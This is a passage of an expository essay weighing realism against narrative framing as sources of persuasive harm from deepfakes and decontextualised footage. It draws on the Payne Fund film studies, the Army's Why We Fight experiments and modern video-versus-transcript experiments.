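# Realism and storytelling as sources of persuasive harm from generative media

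## What the dispute is about and the terms it needs

Generative AI is software that produces new images, voices, video and text from patterns in its training material. Its most feared product is the deepfake, which is audio, an image or a video made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. The philosopher Regina Rini, in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), traces the word to the handle of a Reddit user who gave away a face-swapping tool. The technique drew wide attention in December 2017, mostly as a way of making pornography. People soon worried about its use in politics too, and disagreed about what makes such media dangerous. The obvious explanation is their lifelike appearance, but propagandists managed well enough with pamphlets and crude drawings, and the same software also writes stories, arguments and endless variations on one message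 for very little money.

A White House meeting on May 21, 2025 helps distinguish the two explanations. President Donald Trump played South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, a video of white crosses lining a country road. Trump said they were burial sites, about a thousand of them, all for white farmers. DW's *Fact check* (2025) traced the footage to a protest near the South African town of Newcastle on September 5, 2020. The crosses marked no graves. Volunteers had put them up as symbols after the murder of a farming couple, Glen and Vida Rafferty. A post on X with much the same false explanation had appeared nine days before the meeting and had almost 55 million views by the time DW published. Trump also held up an article with a picture of body bags and said, "These are all white farmers that are being buried." RNZ's *Trump's image of dead 'white farmers' came from Reuters footage in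 Congo* (2025) reports that the picture came from Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where a Reuters journalist had filmed a mass burial after an assault by M23 rebels.

Both images were genuine camera recordings, so they were as realistic as images can be, and a perfect detector of AI fakery would have passed them. Only the account attached to them was deceptive. Such material is usually called decontextualised footage, meaning a real recording presented with a false account of when, where or why it was made.

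Real images and videos are very commonly shared with false captions. PolitiFact (2026) matched a clip that circulated as footage of the Iran war to a 2015 explosion in Tianjin, China, and Full Fact (2026) reported another case in *Video of 2020 market fire in UAE reshared as strike on Israel*. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) collected about 150,000 notes that X users had written, up to January 2026, to flag misleading images and videos. Real media with a false caption made up 60.2 per cent of the image cases and 75.6 per cent of the video cases. AI-generated media made up 16.3 and 12.8 per cent, though its share was rising. The count covers only what volunteers noticed, so it would miss a fake good enough to fool everyone.

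Some of this evidence may also support the realism side. The crosses gave a false account apparent visual support, and the same claim might have spread less without pictures. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) calls an authentic photograph an unusually effective vehicle for a false claim because it lends the claim legitimacy. The White House case therefore shows that deception does not need fabricated images. Testing whether it needs images that look like recordings requires comparisons that change the picture while keeping the account the same, or the reverse.

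### The two positions

The first position starts from Rini's argument that recordings help keep people honest. Most of what anyone knows about public events comes from what other people say, and recordings serve as an "epistemic backstop" for that testimony. Sometimes a recording directly corrects a falsehood. Richard Nixon denied for months any foreknowledge of the Watergate cover-up, then had to hand over a tape of a June 1972 conversation in which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry, and resigned within weeks. More often, Rini thinks, the effect is passive, because people who know they may be recorded take more care over what they say. Both effects weaken if anyone can produce a convincing recording of anything.

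The concern about realism rests on a view that *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* describes as widely held among philosophers, that photographs and videos give perceptual evidence, which has more authority than testimony. Psychologists have a similar idea called the "realism heuristic", which Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*, explain as a tendency to trust audiovisual material over text because it resembles the real world more closely. A synthetic video looks like a recording of a real scene but isn't one. On this view, the danger grows as the fakes improve. The concern also extends to real recordings. Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, note the fear that a politician caught on video will call the video a deepfake.

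Proponents of the rival position doubt that the quality of fakes ever held deceivers back. In *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that observers overestimated the influence of generative AI on the 2024 elections. Anyone who wants to mislead voters can take an image out of context, slow down a clip or say something false. A misleading edit made with simple tools, such as cutting, slowing or splicing, is called a cheapfake. Simon and Altay argue that all such material is "good enough" because the people who take it up want support for a narrative they already favour and care little about resolution. They also argue that the source matters more than the quality of the file. A poor video from an old smartphone will have far more impact if the BBC shares it than a polished video from an ordinary account, because viewers trust the BBC to have checked it.

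Others reach similar conclusions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections and concluded that technology was neither the problem nor the solution. In *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, Sorell (2022) argues that the believability of visual misinformation depends on more than its technical quality.

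This second position is looser than the first because it combines story, repetition and social setting, and a person can accept one of these and reject another. Simon and Altay, for instance, give great weight to narrative and source but doubt that repetition has much effect outside the laboratory, where people tend to rate a statement as truer if they have met it before (the illusory truth effect). Part of their argument is that no form of mass persuasion works very well, which is different from saying that stories work better than pictures.

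The two camps are also concerned with partly different harms. Rini writes about public knowledge, while Simon and Altay write about elections in democracies and grant that the quality of information is crucial in a criminal trial. Few people would deny that a cloned voice asking for a bank transfer has to sound like the person it imitates. The disagreement is about persuasion, which here means changing what large numbers of people believe and feel about public matters. Ching and colleagues reviewed 22 studies published up to April 2024 and found the evidence inconclusive on whether deepfakes are uniquely persuasive, partly because many experiments didn't compare them with, for example, the same falsehood in text.

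### Looking real, being believed and ringing true

Much of the confusion comes from the word "realistic", which covers at least three things. Photorealism is a property of the file, the degree to which an image, voice or video looks or sounds like a recording of something real. Perceived genuineness is a viewer's belief that the event shown took place and that somebody recorded it. Perceived realism is a viewer's sense that a story is plausible and true to life, which doesn't require believing that any of it was recorded.

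A narrative is a message that presents a sequence of events in which characters act and are acted upon. Narrative framing means placing an image or claim inside a story that gives it a meaning and someone to blame. The footage of the crosses showed a road, cars and crosses, which is very little narrative, and the framing added the killers and the victims. Transportation is psychologists' term for being absorbed in a story, with attention, feeling and mental imagery focused on its events.

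The properties come apart in ordinary examples.

| Example | Photorealism | Perceived genuineness | Perceived realism | Narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon film about a family that loses its farm | Low | None | Can be high | Yes |
| Novel about the same family | None | None | Can be high | Yes |
| Documentary with scenes staged for the camera | High | High, until viewers learn of the staging | Usually high | Yes |
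| Deepfake of a politician insulting voters | High | Varies from viewer to viewer | High if the remark sounds like the politician | Often just one remark |
| The 2020 crosses with the 2025 account | Complete | High | Depends on what the viewer already thinks of South Africa | Supplied by the account |

In the last row, viewers who took the crosses footage for a genuine recording were right, but they were mistaken about which event it showed. A measure that checked only whether the footage was genuine would have reinforced that mistake. A provenance record, which is data attached to a file that states where it came from and how it was edited, might have helped, but only if it gave the date and place and viewers looked at it.

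### Believing an event and changing one's mind

A viewer can believe that a video is genuine without changing their opinions. MIT News' *Is watching believing?* quotes the researcher David Rand on stain remover advertisements, in which a stained shirt goes into the wash and comes out clean. Rand says that whether viewers think the result is real or a trick and how much they then want to buy the product "don't have to be tightly related".

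*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (2021), by Wittenberg, Tappin, Rand and a colleague, distinguishes between believing that a recorded event happened and being persuaded by it. Participants watched persuasive clips or read detailed transcripts of them. After a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders calling for free public college, they were asked whether Sanders had said that tuition should be free and whether they agreed. People may be sure that he said it and remain unpersuaded, or they may doubt a clip and still be persuaded because it fits what they already think.

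The persuasive effect of a message is the difference in belief, attitude or intention between people who saw it and comparable people who did not. Persuasive harm is damage caused when a message changes what people believe, feel or do. This definition excludes some serious injuries, such as the humiliation a pornographic deepfake can cause the person in it even when every viewer knows it is fake.

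Measuring a message's effect requires comparable groups of people, which are hard to find. A randomised experiment creates them by assigning people at random to see one message, another or none. The groups are then alike on average, so a later gap between them that is larger than chance would produce is the effect of the message. A standardised effect size such as Cohen's d is the gap between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual answers, which allows comparison between studies that use different rating scales.

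The two experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues had 7,609 American participants in total. People who watched a video believed more strongly that the event had happened than people who read a transcript, by 0.26 and 0.28 standard deviations. The differences in attitudes were smaller, at 0.08 and 0.11 standard deviations in favour of video. If answers follow a bell curve, the average video viewer was more convinced that the event had happened than about 60 per cent of transcript readers, and agreed with the message more strongly than 53 or 54 per cent of them.

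### A small model of what realism adds

Some arithmetic shows what is at stake between the two positions. The model is purely illustrative: it comes from no published study and its numbers are invented. Let *p* be the share of viewers who think a video genuine. Let *a* be the average shift in attitude among those viewers, and *b* the average shift among the rest, who think it fake or are unsure. The average shift over the whole audience is then

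*p·a + (1 − p)·b*

If extra realism works only by convincing more people that the video is genuine, it changes *p* and leaves *a* and *b* alone. What it adds is therefore

(change in *p*) × (*a − b*)

Suppose attitudes are measured on a 100-point scale, and a fake shifts the attitudes of viewers it convinces by *a* = 5 points and those of other viewers by *b* = 3 points. A crude fake that convinces 30 per cent of viewers produces an average shift of 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.6 points. A much better fake that convinces 60 per cent produces an average shift of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2 points. Doubling the number of people fooled increases the average shift by 0.6 points, or a sixth. If a warning persuaded every viewer that the better fake was false, and did nothing else, the average shift would still be 3 points.

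The result depends on *b*. If *b* is zero, so that people who see through a fake are unaffected, the same improvement doubles the average shift, from 1.5 to 3. If *b* is −1, so that they turn against the message, the shift more than triples, from 0.8 to 2.6. Those who fear lifelike fakes in effect assume that *b* is small or negative, while those who stress story assume that it is close to *a*. Experiments can test this, but not simply by comparing believers with doubters after they have watched. People who accept a video as genuine may already have leaned its way, so the two groups would differ for reasons unrelated to the video.

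The model leaves out several ways realism could matter. A vivid image may raise both *a* and *b*. If each rises by one point in the example, the better fake produces 5.2. Realism may also affect who watches. Rand suggests that video may catch the eye in a newsfeed more than text would, but the experiment could not show this because it put the material in front of everyone. Realism may affect sharing too. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI-generated images were over-represented among the most viral 1 per cent of the flagged image posts, at 1.56 times their share of all such posts, and AI-generated videos at 1.25 times. Nobody knows how much of that is due to realism, since AI images can also be strange, funny or flattering to one side. Finally, the model covers only attitudes. A voter who believes a fake announcement that the polling station has closed may stay at home without changing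 any political attitude, and that harm depends almost entirely on the voter taking the announcement as genuine.

Total harm also depends on how many people a message reaches and how often. On the invented figures, the better fake shown once to 10,000 people produces 42,000 points of attitude shift, while the crude one shown once to a million produces 3.6 million. Repeat viewings may add less than the first, and the harm done by a shift in attitude depends on what people go on to do. Even so, a hundredfold difference in reach outweighs any plausible difference in how well the fakes are made.

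## What film experiments found from 1929 to 1945

Psychologists ran their first large experiments on persuasive films when cinema was the new medium that frightened people. Weekly ticket sales in the United States rose from about 40 million in 1922 to 90 million at the end of the decade, according to *Milestones in Mass Communication Research* (Lowery and De Fleur, 1983), and the audience in 1929 included an estimated 17 million children under fourteen. In 1928 William H. Short of the Motion Picture Research Council invited psychologists, sociologists and educators to study how films affected children. A private foundation, the Payne Fund, paid for thirteen investigations between 1929 and 1932, now known as the Payne Fund studies. During the Second World War the US Army ran a second series on its own recruits. Neither series compared a lifelike film with a less lifelike version of the same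 story. The results still matter to the dispute over realism and storytelling because films that looked about equally real had very unequal effects.

### How Peterson and Thurstone measured attitudes

In *Motion Pictures and the Social Attitudes of Children* (1933), Peterson and Thurstone asked whether ordinary commercial films changed what pupils thought about nationality, race, war, crime and punishment. Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, was a pioneer of the attitude scale, a questionnaire that turns agreement with a list of statements into a number. On the scale for attitudes to Germans, "The Germans as a race are very pleasant people" had a value of 4.6 and "I don't trust the Germans" a value of 9.7. Pupils ticked the statements they agreed with, without seeing the values, and their score was the median value of those statements. For a few topics, pupils compared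 pairs instead. For example, they read "speeder" and "pickpocket" and underlined the one they thought deserved the heavier punishment.

The procedure hardly changed from town to town. A school gave its pupils the scale and told them they would fill it in again in about two weeks. A week or more later, the pupils received tickets to a film, usually at a special matinee in the local cinema. They signed the tickets, so Peterson and Thurstone knew who had gone. The school gave the scale again the morning after the film, and Peterson and Thurstone treated the change in the group's mean score as the film's effect.

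Peterson and Thurstone chose their films by going through the publicity material for between 600 and 800 titles and having a small committee watch the promising ones. They wanted films with "affective value", meaning emotional force, on the issue being studied. The films also had to be recent and well made enough that old fashions and poor photography would not distract the children. In effect, they tried to keep constant how convincing the pictures looked.

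Peterson and Thurstone made their first attempt at a Chicago high school in the spring of 1929. They showed pupils four films, including *The Jazz Singer*, that might have affected their views of Jews, Russians and Germans. Most of the shifts went in the expected direction, but none was larger than chance could explain. It was hard to find films that Chicago pupils had not already had a chance to see, so Peterson and Thurstone moved to small Illinois towns where children were "less sophisticated as far as motion pictures are concerned".

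### From no measurable effect to a very large one

The table gives the main results for films shown singly in these towns. The scales ran from roughly 0 to 11.

| Film | Attitude measured | Pupils or students | Change in mean score | Change divided by its probable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Birth of a Nation* | Black Americans | 434 | 1.48, less favourable | 25.5 |
| *Son of the Gods* | Chinese people | 182 | 1.22, more favourable | 17.5 |
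| *All Quiet on the Western Front* | War | 214 | 0.68, less favourable | 15.0 |
| *The Criminal Code* (high school) | Punishing criminals | 276 | 0.50, more lenient | 11.7 |
| *The Criminal Code* (college) | Punishing criminals | 246 | 0.49, more lenient | 12.2 |
| *Four Sons* | Germans | 133 | 0.38, more favourable | 5.4 |
| *Alibi* | Punishing criminals | 352 | 0.07, more lenient | 1.7 |
| *The Valiant* | Capital punishment | 501 | 0.05, less favourable | 1.4 |

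The last column is in probable errors, a unit now rarely used. If a film had no effect, half of all measured changes would be smaller than one probable error. A probable error is about 0.67 of the standard error that researchers use today, so 25.5 probable errors is about 17 standard errors. The usual modern threshold for ruling out chance is about two standard errors, or three probable errors. The result for *The Birth of a Nation* was far above this threshold, while the results for *Alibi* and *The Valiant* were below it.

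*The Birth of a Nation* toured the United States as a roadshow between 1915 and 1919 and returned to cinemas in 1931 with a soundtrack. Peterson and Thurstone, who regarded it as powerful propaganda against Black people, tested it in Crystal Lake, a town of 3,700 with no Black residents. The school superintendent thought very few of the children had ever seen a Black person. The pupils' mean score fell from 7.41 to 5.93. Before the film, the mean was close to the value of a statement that nobody should condemn all Black people for the actions of some (7.3). Afterwards, it was closer to that of a statement professing no interest in Black people's social standing (5.4).

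A fall of 1.48 is about one standard deviation of the scores before the film, which is very large for a single message. The standard deviation grew from 1.4 to 2.2, so some pupils must have shifted much further than the average, and others very little or even in the opposite direction.

*Son of the Gods* tells the story of Sam Lee, an attractive young man whom people like but never quite accept because he is Chinese, and it treats Chinese life and culture with sympathy. Pupils in Geneva became much more favourable to Chinese people after watching it. Pupils in West Chicago saw *Welcome Danger*, a Harold Lloyd comedy with criminal conspirators in an underground Chinatown, and moved 0.17 in the unfavourable direction. Comparing films shown in different towns needs a lot of caution, because these two groups were a full step apart before seeing either film, at 6.72 and 5.71, even though the towns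 were neighbours and the pupils answered the same questionnaire on the same day. The different results may therefore not be due to one film telling a story about a person and the other using a stereotype as the background to some jokes.

*Journey's End*, a war film like *All Quiet on the Western Front*, had only a very small effect on 301 pupils in Batavia. Peterson and Thurstone found nothing in the set-up to explain this and guessed that the film was "too sophisticated in its propaganda" for high school pupils. *Hide Out*, about a college bootlegger, did not change the views of 254 pupils on prohibition. A big-city censor board had banned *Alibi* as antisocial, apparently without need. The gambler in *Street of Chance* was interesting and likeable, but pupils in Mendota judged gambling more harshly after seeing the film.

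### How long the changes lasted

Peterson and Thurstone retested pupils at several schools months later. In Crystal Lake, 62 per cent of the original effect remained among 350 pupils after five months. In Geneva, 62 per cent remained after five months and 60 per cent after nineteen, though the later test covered only 76 pupils. In Watseka, where the high school pupils had seen *The Criminal Code*, 78 per cent remained after nine months. Pupils in Genoa were slightly more favourable to Germans six months after *Four Sons* than they had been the morning after. Genoa had no cinema with regular showings, and Peterson and Thurstone suggested that the children had kept talking about the film because seeing one was such a rare event.

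In Paxton, the effect of *All Quiet on the Western Front* reversed. Among the 138 pupils whom Peterson and Thurstone could retest, the film had moved the average attitude 0.60 steps against war. Eight months later, the average had moved back 0.90 steps, leaving the pupils more favourable to war than before they saw the film. "We have no explanation for this effect," Peterson and Thurstone wrote, though they felt sure that other propaganda had reached the children in the meantime.

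The reversal weakens the other long-term figures too. Within months, something unknown changed the attitudes of the Paxton pupils more than the film had. An unknown influence could also have changed attitudes in Geneva or Crystal Lake and been mistaken for a lasting effect of the film. Separating the film's effect from other influences would have required an untreated group, meaning pupils from the same town who answered the same questions without seeing the film, and the town experiments had none.

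### Several films on one subject

Peterson and Thurstone did use untreated groups at Mooseheart, a community that the Loyal Order of Moose, a fraternal order, ran for the children of its dead members. In the summer of 1931 they divided about 750 children into five groups, each a cross-section of the whole, and varied which films each group saw. They began with the two war films.

| Films seen | Pupils | Change against war | Change minus the untreated group's 0.12 |
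|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 0.12 | 0 |
| *All Quiet on the Western Front* | 152 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| *Journey's End* | 147 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| *All Quiet*, then *Journey's End* | 148 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| *Journey's End*, then *All Quiet* | 148 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

The children who saw no film moved 0.12 steps against war in two weeks, perhaps by chance, and the last column subtracts this change. The table gives no good evidence for Peterson and Thurstone's conclusion that the two films had a cumulative effect. Pupils who saw both films moved by 0.37 or 0.42, compared with 0.37 for *All Quiet* alone and the 0.58 expected if the separate effects had added up. Peterson and Thurstone pointed out that the ratio of change to probable error was highest in the groups that saw both films, but in the group that saw *All Quiet* first, the ratio was higher because the measurement was slightly more precise,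 not because the change was larger. With groups of this size, the data can't rule out that the effects added up.

The Mooseheart results also suggest that the contrast between Paxton and Batavia may have come partly from differences between the towns rather than the films. Among children at Mooseheart, *Journey's End* had more than half the effect of *All Quiet*, and the gap of 0.16 could be due to chance.

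The second Mooseheart experiment used three prison films and the scale on punishing criminals, where a fall means more leniency. *The Big House* alone changed the mean by −0.01 and *Numbered Men* alone by +0.04, both negligible. Children who saw both changed by −0.20. Those who saw these two and *The Criminal Code* changed by −0.39, and the untreated group by +0.03. (The printed mean after three films, 4.53, must be a misprint. A starting mean of 5.22 and a change of −0.39 give 4.83, which also fits the printed average for all the film groups combined.)

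The result for *The Big House* and *Numbered Men* is the most relevant to concerns about a stream of messages that are each too weak to notice, but it is fragile. Measured against the untreated group, the change is −0.23, or about 1.7 standard errors, slightly short of the modern threshold for statistical significance. The result for three films is statistically firmer but harder to interpret, because *The Criminal Code* alone had moved pupils in Watseka by 0.50, more than all three films together moved pupils at Mooseheart, and nobody at Mooseheart saw it alone. Most modern work on repetition also examines one claim heard many times, which is different from several films with one moral.

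The effects of the prison films lasted longer than those of the war films. All of the change produced by the prison films remained after four months. The war films had moved the combined groups by 0.46, but only 0.10 of this remained after four months, less than the untreated children had drifted in two weeks.

### What the spread of results implies about realism

All these films showed real actors performing in front of a camera, and the people, rooms and trenches looked about as lifelike in a film that failed as in one that succeeded. Because realism hardly varied, it cannot easily explain why one film moved pupils by 1.48 steps and another by 0.05. Most of the difference must come from the stories, the subjects, what the pupils already knew, or the towns.

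Image quality varied a little between the films, and the results ran against what the realism side would predict. *The Birth of a Nation* had the largest effect of all, although it was sixteen years old and had the dated clothes and photography that Peterson and Thurstone had hoped to avoid. One old film is weak evidence, especially when the audience had almost no direct experience of its subject.

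These results do not show that realism is unimportant. Peterson and Thurstone did not test the same story as a cartoon, a stage play or a printed text, so nobody can tell whether *The Birth of a Nation* would have changed pupils' attitudes as much without its photography. Films could have needed lifelike pictures to persuade anyone, or the pictures could have added to a film's effect only if the story was already good.

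Presumably few pupils in Geneva thought that *Son of the Gods* was genuine footage of Sam Lee's life. If so, nearly all of the 1.22 steps came from viewers who knew that they were watching actors, and a film can have a large persuasive effect without viewers believing that its events took place. However, Peterson and Thurstone did not ask the pupils about this, and schoolchildren may have taken a film set in the American past for accurate history even if they recognised the acting. Fiction also differs from an exposed deepfake in an important way. A viewer who sees through a deepfake learns that somebody was trying to deceive them, and nobody watching *Son of the Gods* had reason to think so.

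### Weaknesses of the Payne Fund evidence

The most serious fault is that the experiments in the towns had no untreated groups. Lowery and De Fleur write that Peterson and Thurstone made no attempt to use control groups, which overlooks Mooseheart but is true of the experiments behind every large effect in the first table. Outside events are unlikely to explain a shift of 1.48 steps from one week to the next, but they could well explain small shifts, given the drift of 0.12 at Mooseheart.

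Pupils could also have guessed the purpose of the study, and some may have given the answers they thought the adults wanted. The researchers did not openly link the questionnaire to the film, but a child who answered questions about Germans, received a ticket at school to a film about Germans and then answered the same questions the next morning could easily see the connection. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because pupils who saw *Alibi* and *The Valiant* had the same opportunity to guess and their answers hardly changed.

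Peterson and Thurstone picked films for their emotional force on one issue, so their results show what a well-chosen film could do and probably overstate the effect of an ordinary one. They also tested children in towns outside Chicago, where children had seen fewer films. The pupils of Crystal Lake had little else, from other films or from life, to weigh against *The Birth of a Nation*. A viewer who scrolls past hundreds of clips a day has far more to compare each one with.

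W. S. Dysinger and Christian Ruckmick, also Payne Fund researchers, recorded the skin responses and breathing of about 150 viewers. Children reacted strongly to scenes of danger and tragedy, while adults reacted very little, and the researchers concluded that adults had learned to discount films as fantasy. That would favour the realism side, since it implies that knowing "this is only a film" protects people. But they measured excitement during the film, not opinions after it. Knox College students, who were closer to adults, changed their views on punishment after *The Criminal Code* almost exactly as much as the high school pupils did.

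The sociologist Herbert Blumer collected written accounts from 1,823 young people of how films had affected them, and interviewed 135 of them. They described copying film stars' clothes and manners, daydreaming about the plots and being frightened for weeks. One college student had read the story of *Wings* in advance and was determined not to cry at the film, but cried anyway. The accounts are good evidence that people can be absorbed in what they know to be made up. But they can't reliably show how much films changed anyone, because they rest on memory and the writers couldn't know how they would have turned out without films.

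Harrisson, of the British research organisation Mass Observation, called the whole series the only thorough film research ever undertaken but objected, in Documentary News Letter (1940), that it dealt exclusively with children and relied almost entirely on direct questionnaires. This is a little unfair to Peterson and Thurstone, who also tested college students and measured change instead of asking people to report it. Thurstone published their study privately in 1932, a year before the official volume, and recommended the private version to readers. The Mead Project (2007), an online archive of early social psychology, suggests that he may have wanted no association with the rest of the series.

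### The Army's *Why We Fight* films

In 1942 General George C. Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, asked the Hollywood director Frank Capra for films that would explain to recruits why they were fighting. Capra produced seven documentaries of about 50 minutes each, called *Why We Fight*. They consisted largely of real footage from newsreels and captured propaganda, combined with animated maps, music, trick photography and some shots of actors. The narrative framing was heavy, with a narrator tying the material together into the story of the war.

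Army psychologists tested these films. Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield reported the results in *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949), which Lowery and De Fleur summarise in detail. The best-known experiment tested *The Battle of Britain*, a film about how British resistance had defeated the German air attacks of 1940. About 4,200 soldiers took part, and half of them saw the film. The researchers assigned whole companies to see it or not, after matching them on age, region of birth and test scores. A week later, the soldiers filled in an anonymous questionnaire that the Army presented as a general opinion survey, with irrelevant questions added to hide its purpose. This design avoided most of the faults of the small-town experiments.

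| Type of question | Answer | Did not see the film | Saw the film | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The RAF saved its planes on the ground by scattering them around the airfields | 21% | 78% | 57 |
| Interpretation | Germany bombed Britain in order to invade and conquer it | 43% | 58% | 15 |
| Interpretation | Determined British resistance prevented the invasion | 48% | 70% | 22 |
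| Motivation | Would rather join the fighting overseas than serve in the United States | 38% | 41% | 3 |
| Motivation | Unconditional surrender is important | 60% | 62% | 2 |

The researchers treated gaps of up to six points as possibly due to chance. The film taught facts very well and changed how soldiers interpreted the events it described. It had almost no effect on their willingness to fight, which the Army had commissioned it to increase. It also barely changed their general opinions of the British. The largest gap on these questions was seven points, on whether Britain was doing all it could to win the war, and most of the others were two or three. The other *Why We Fight* films that the Army tested had similar effects.

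Soldiers learned from *The Battle of Britain* but remained about as willing to fight as before. Disbelief does not explain this, because almost all of them accepted the film as true. When researchers asked about it, 65 per cent called it a true picture of what had happened, 33 per cent thought it essentially true but sometimes one-sided, and only 2 per cent thought it untrue. In group discussions, some soldiers suspected that the shots of Hitler and his staff showed Hollywood actors, though the footage was genuine, and some noticed the same German plane being shot down several times.

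Hovland and his colleagues offered several explanations. Recruits had already absorbed a good deal about the war from newspapers and newsreels, so such material may already have persuaded most of those it could. Few had known how the RAF parked its planes, so the film could still teach them that. Willingness to fight also depends on family, social pressure and the fear of death, which a 50-minute film can do little to change.

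The fiction films shown in Crystal Lake and Geneva changed attitudes much more than these documentaries did. This doesn't show that stories about invented characters persuade better, because any of several other differences between the studies could explain the gap. The fiction audiences were children who answered the next morning, while the documentary audiences were soldiers who answered a week later. Only the soldiers had a comparison group. The children also knew almost nothing about the people the films portrayed, whereas the soldiers had been hearing about the British for years.

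The Army found one clear advantage of realism, which was that soldiers liked watching it more. At screenings of *The War*, a series of short newsreel-style features, viewers pressed one button when they liked what they saw and another when they didn't. They much preferred footage of real action to Hollywood reconstructions with actors and props, and lost interest when the film just showed somebody talking. The samples were rough, but the results give some support to the idea that realism affects who keeps watching.

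### Opinions that changed more after nine weeks

Some soldiers answered the questionnaire one week after seeing *The Battle of Britain*, and others after nine weeks. As expected, the nine-week group remembered less, and knew only about half as many of the facts. The film's effect on opinions was smaller after nine weeks on about a third of the fifteen opinion questions, but larger on more than half. Hovland and his colleagues called this growth a "sleeper effect".

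The Army researchers could not fully explain why some changes in opinion grew over time. Growth was more likely among men who had already leaned towards the opinion, and it seemed to favour general opinions over specific ones, perhaps because a general opinion can survive the loss of the facts that first supported it. Hovland and Weiss (1951) considered another possibility, that people remember a message but forget who sent it. Somebody who first resisted a film because it came from the Army might accept its point once they no longer connected the two. The Army study could not test this because it had only one source, so Hovland and Weiss gave people identical messages from trustworthy and untrustworthy sources. If the idea is right, knowing that a source is dubious protects people only while they connect it with the message.

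The 1949 evidence was weak. Different men supplied the one-week and nine-week figures, and with fifteen questions, some figures would rise by chance. The Payne Fund results contain similar hints of a rise, such as the 123 per cent for *Four Sons* in Genoa, but that increase was 0.09 of a step among 87 pupils, which chance could easily produce.

### Why one film cannot stand for all films

War Department agencies kept asking the researchers which medium worked best. In one experiment on teaching map reading, some soldiers saw a 43-minute sound film and others a 50-minute set of still pictures with a lecture. On the test afterwards, the film group averaged 46.6 per cent, the still-picture group 48.2 per cent and an untaught group 39.5 per cent, so the moving pictures had no advantage over the still ones. In a 1945 experiment without pictures, soldiers heard a recorded radio commentary arguing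 that the war against Japan would be long. One version gave only arguments for this view, and the other included some opposing arguments. The share of soldiers who expected the war to last more than a year and a half rose from 37 to 59 per cent with the one-sided version and from 38 to 59 per cent with the two-sided one, while it fell by two points among men who heard neither.

Those increases match the biggest change of interpretation produced by *The Battle of Britain*, a film with aerial combat and an orchestra. This doesn't show that radio is as persuasive as film, because the programmes dealt with different questions and each was a single product that may have been unusually good or bad of its kind. According to a June 1949 summary of the Army research in Items, the bulletin of the Social Science Research Council, comparing two media requires "a sizable sample of products of each medium",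 for the same reason that an experiment needs a sample of people.

Peterson and Thurstone's results give a rough idea of how much this matters. For the nine films in the towns with a figure on an attitude scale, the effects range from zero to 1.48 steps, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. Suppose that the products of some other medium vary just as much, and that the two media are equally persuasive on average. An experimenter picks *k* products of each at random and compares the average effects. Even with an unlimited audience, the difference will vary from one such experiment to the next with a standard deviation of

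0.5 × √(2/*k*)

With one product of each kind, this error is about 0.7 of a step, more than the whole effect of *All Quiet on the Western Front* in Paxton. With twenty of each, it falls to about 0.16. A larger audience reduces only the error from differences between viewers, which was already below 0.1 with 434 pupils. The figure of 0.5 is approximate, since the films also differed in subject, scale and town, but the problem would remain if it were half as large. An experiment that compares one deepfake with one written article has the same problem, and recruiting ten thousand more participants will not solve it.

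## How realistic images change belief, and how far belief changes attitudes

The film experiments of the 1930s and 1940s could not isolate the effect of realism, because all the films looked about equally real. More recent experiments vary realism, either by giving people the same message as a video, a sound recording or a text, or by comparing genuine footage with a fake. They test parts of a chain of effects that most warnings about deepfakes assume: lifelike detail lowers suspicion, unsuspicious viewers believe the event happened, and that belief changes their opinion of the people or policies involved.

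### Why a lifelike image might persuade

The usual explanation for why realistic images change belief is the realism heuristic, a mental shortcut that leads people to trust video because it resembles the world. *Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, 2025) traces the idea to the communication researcher Sundar, who argued in 2008 that the form of a message triggers shortcuts that shape how people judge it.

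Lee and Hameleers (2025) explain in *Effects of Health-related Deepfakes on Misperceptions* that people treat a photograph as evidence, in a way they would not treat a description, because it is a trace of the scene in front of the camera, much as a footprint is a trace of a foot. People also tend to assume that others are telling the truth until something makes them doubt it. They may be less likely to consider whether a claim makes sense when they see and hear someone make it than when they read it.

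Vividness may also make a picture more persuasive. A picture rich in sensory detail leaves a strong memory, which people may later mistake for a memory of the event. Processing fluency, the ease with which people take something in, may also play a part. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, cite experiments in which claims were more credible when presented with legible type, clean audio or a photograph that gave no evidence for them. This may be because easy material feels familiar, and familiar claims seem truer.

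Realistic images can fail to change belief. More detail gives a forger more to get wrong, and viewers who know about deepfakes may withhold judgement on everything, including real footage. People can also believe an event happened without changing their attitudes, or change their attitudes without believing it happened. Petrova (2026) describes an experiment with the second result in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*.

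Even when realism raises belief and belief shifts attitudes, realism changes attitudes less than it changes belief, because the two effects multiply. Suppose realism raises belief by 0.25 standard deviations, and each additional standard deviation of belief shifts attitudes by 0.33 standard deviations. Realism then shifts attitudes by only 0.25 × 0.33, or about 0.08 standard deviations.

### Video against a transcript

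Those invented figures are close to what Wittenberg and colleagues found in 2021. Their first experiment used 48 political adverts, and their second used 24 widely watched YouTube clips about Covid-19. Each participant went through three or four topics, and for each one the researchers randomly assigned them to watch the clip, read a transcript that also described the pictures, or receive nothing. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations.

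| Outcome and comparison | Political adverts | Covid-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened, video minus transcript | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message, video minus transcript | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Agreement with the message, transcript minus nothing | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Willingness to share, video minus transcript | 0.08 | 0.08 |

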